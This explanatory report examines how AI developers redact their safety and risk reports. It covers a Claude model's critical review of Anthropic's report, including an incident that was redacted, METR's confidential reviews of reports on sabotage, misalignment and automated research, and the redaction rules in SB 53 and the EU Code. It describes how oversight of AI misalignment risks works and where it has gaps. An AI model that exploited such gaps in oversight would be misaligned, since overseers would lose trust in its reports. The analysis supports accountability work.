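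The model first noted its conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It judged the section candid and largely faithful, and found no claim that it thought was knowingly false. It also made several criticisms, which Anthropic published. It called one passage "more reassuring than the full record supports", because a mechanism for keeping certain material out of training data had failed repeatedly. Some tests had also leaked into the training data, which shows that a company can contaminate its own tests even if it never publishes the questions.

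The model's main complaint about secrecy was that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that it considered among the most informative about how well its models were aligned. The model argued that Anthropic could have published a summary without the sensitive details, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic called the criticisms broadly fair and said it had added some nuance to the section in response, but it still left the incident out.

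The review's praise is weak evidence by itself, since Anthropic trained the reviewing model, chose its task and published the result. The criticisms are more credible because they count against Anthropic, and readers learn something from the one about the incident that they couldn't have worked out from a blacked-out passage. Anthropic may have had a reason for the redaction that the model missed, such as a promise to another company. But the two published grounds for redaction usually justify removing details, most of which a summary would leave out anyway.

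Outside readers still have to guess what else is missing. The August report moderately improved thezvi's opinion of Anthropic, on the assumption that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". He hadn't expected Anthropic to reveal so many mistakes. His assumption is reasonable given the company's behaviour, but readers can't use it to learn what was in the missing passages.

### Outside review under confidentiality

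The obvious remedy is to have a reviewer read the redacted text, as METR has done several times. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on the unredacted version of the report on Opus 4.6. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists non-public evidence that METR used, including a version of the reviewed report containing five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review of that report, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

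In return, the reviewer accepts limits on what it can publish. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. The terms have varied since then. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) describe different arrangements for parts of the same August report.

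| What METR reviewed | What it could see | What the company could do | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a version without guardrails, and its raw reasoning | Withhold approval, and block conclusions that depended on non-public information | It changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's check |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Anthropic made no redactions, and METR made minor changes after its feedback |
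| Automated research section, November 2026 | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Redact any non-public information | All redactions that were important to its conclusions |

METR's staff reviewed the misalignment section using only the internal report, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic's own model had access to more, since it could compare the draft with Slack messages and code. An outside reviewer who has only the report can find weak arguments in it, but is unlikely to discover an incident that the company left out of every version.

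A statement that the company made no redactions is reassuring about the review it appears in, but less informative about the company's reviews in general if the company can veto publication. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews and vetoes the three harshest. The public sees seven, all of which can truthfully include that statement. No evidence suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI has vetoed a METR review, but under such terms the public might never find out.

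The November arrangement is better in this respect because METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information. METR's pilot with four companies ended with a similar statement that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from cases noted in the report. Readers then know whether they have seen the whole argument, even if they can't examine all the evidence.

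METR also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, whereas Anthropic had published the conclusion that they had not. Outsiders could not settle this from the August report because the most relevant measures were redacted. Jurkovic and colleagues began their review before Anthropic announced its plans for independent evaluators, so they expect METR's later work with the company to follow new terms as well.

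### What the law lets developers redact

Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, but doesn't have to send it to the state. California's emergency office receives separate confidential summaries of risks from internal use, so it should learn something about a model like Model 2 even if the developer publishes nothing.

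The EU Code of Practice distinguishes more clearly between what the regulator sees and what the public sees. The AI Office gets the full report on a model. When the company publishes a summary, it may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine its safeguards, but it must describe the risk assessment results at a high level. Developers in both places can therefore keep a test method from the public as a trade secret, but only in Europe is there a regulator that routinely gets to read it.
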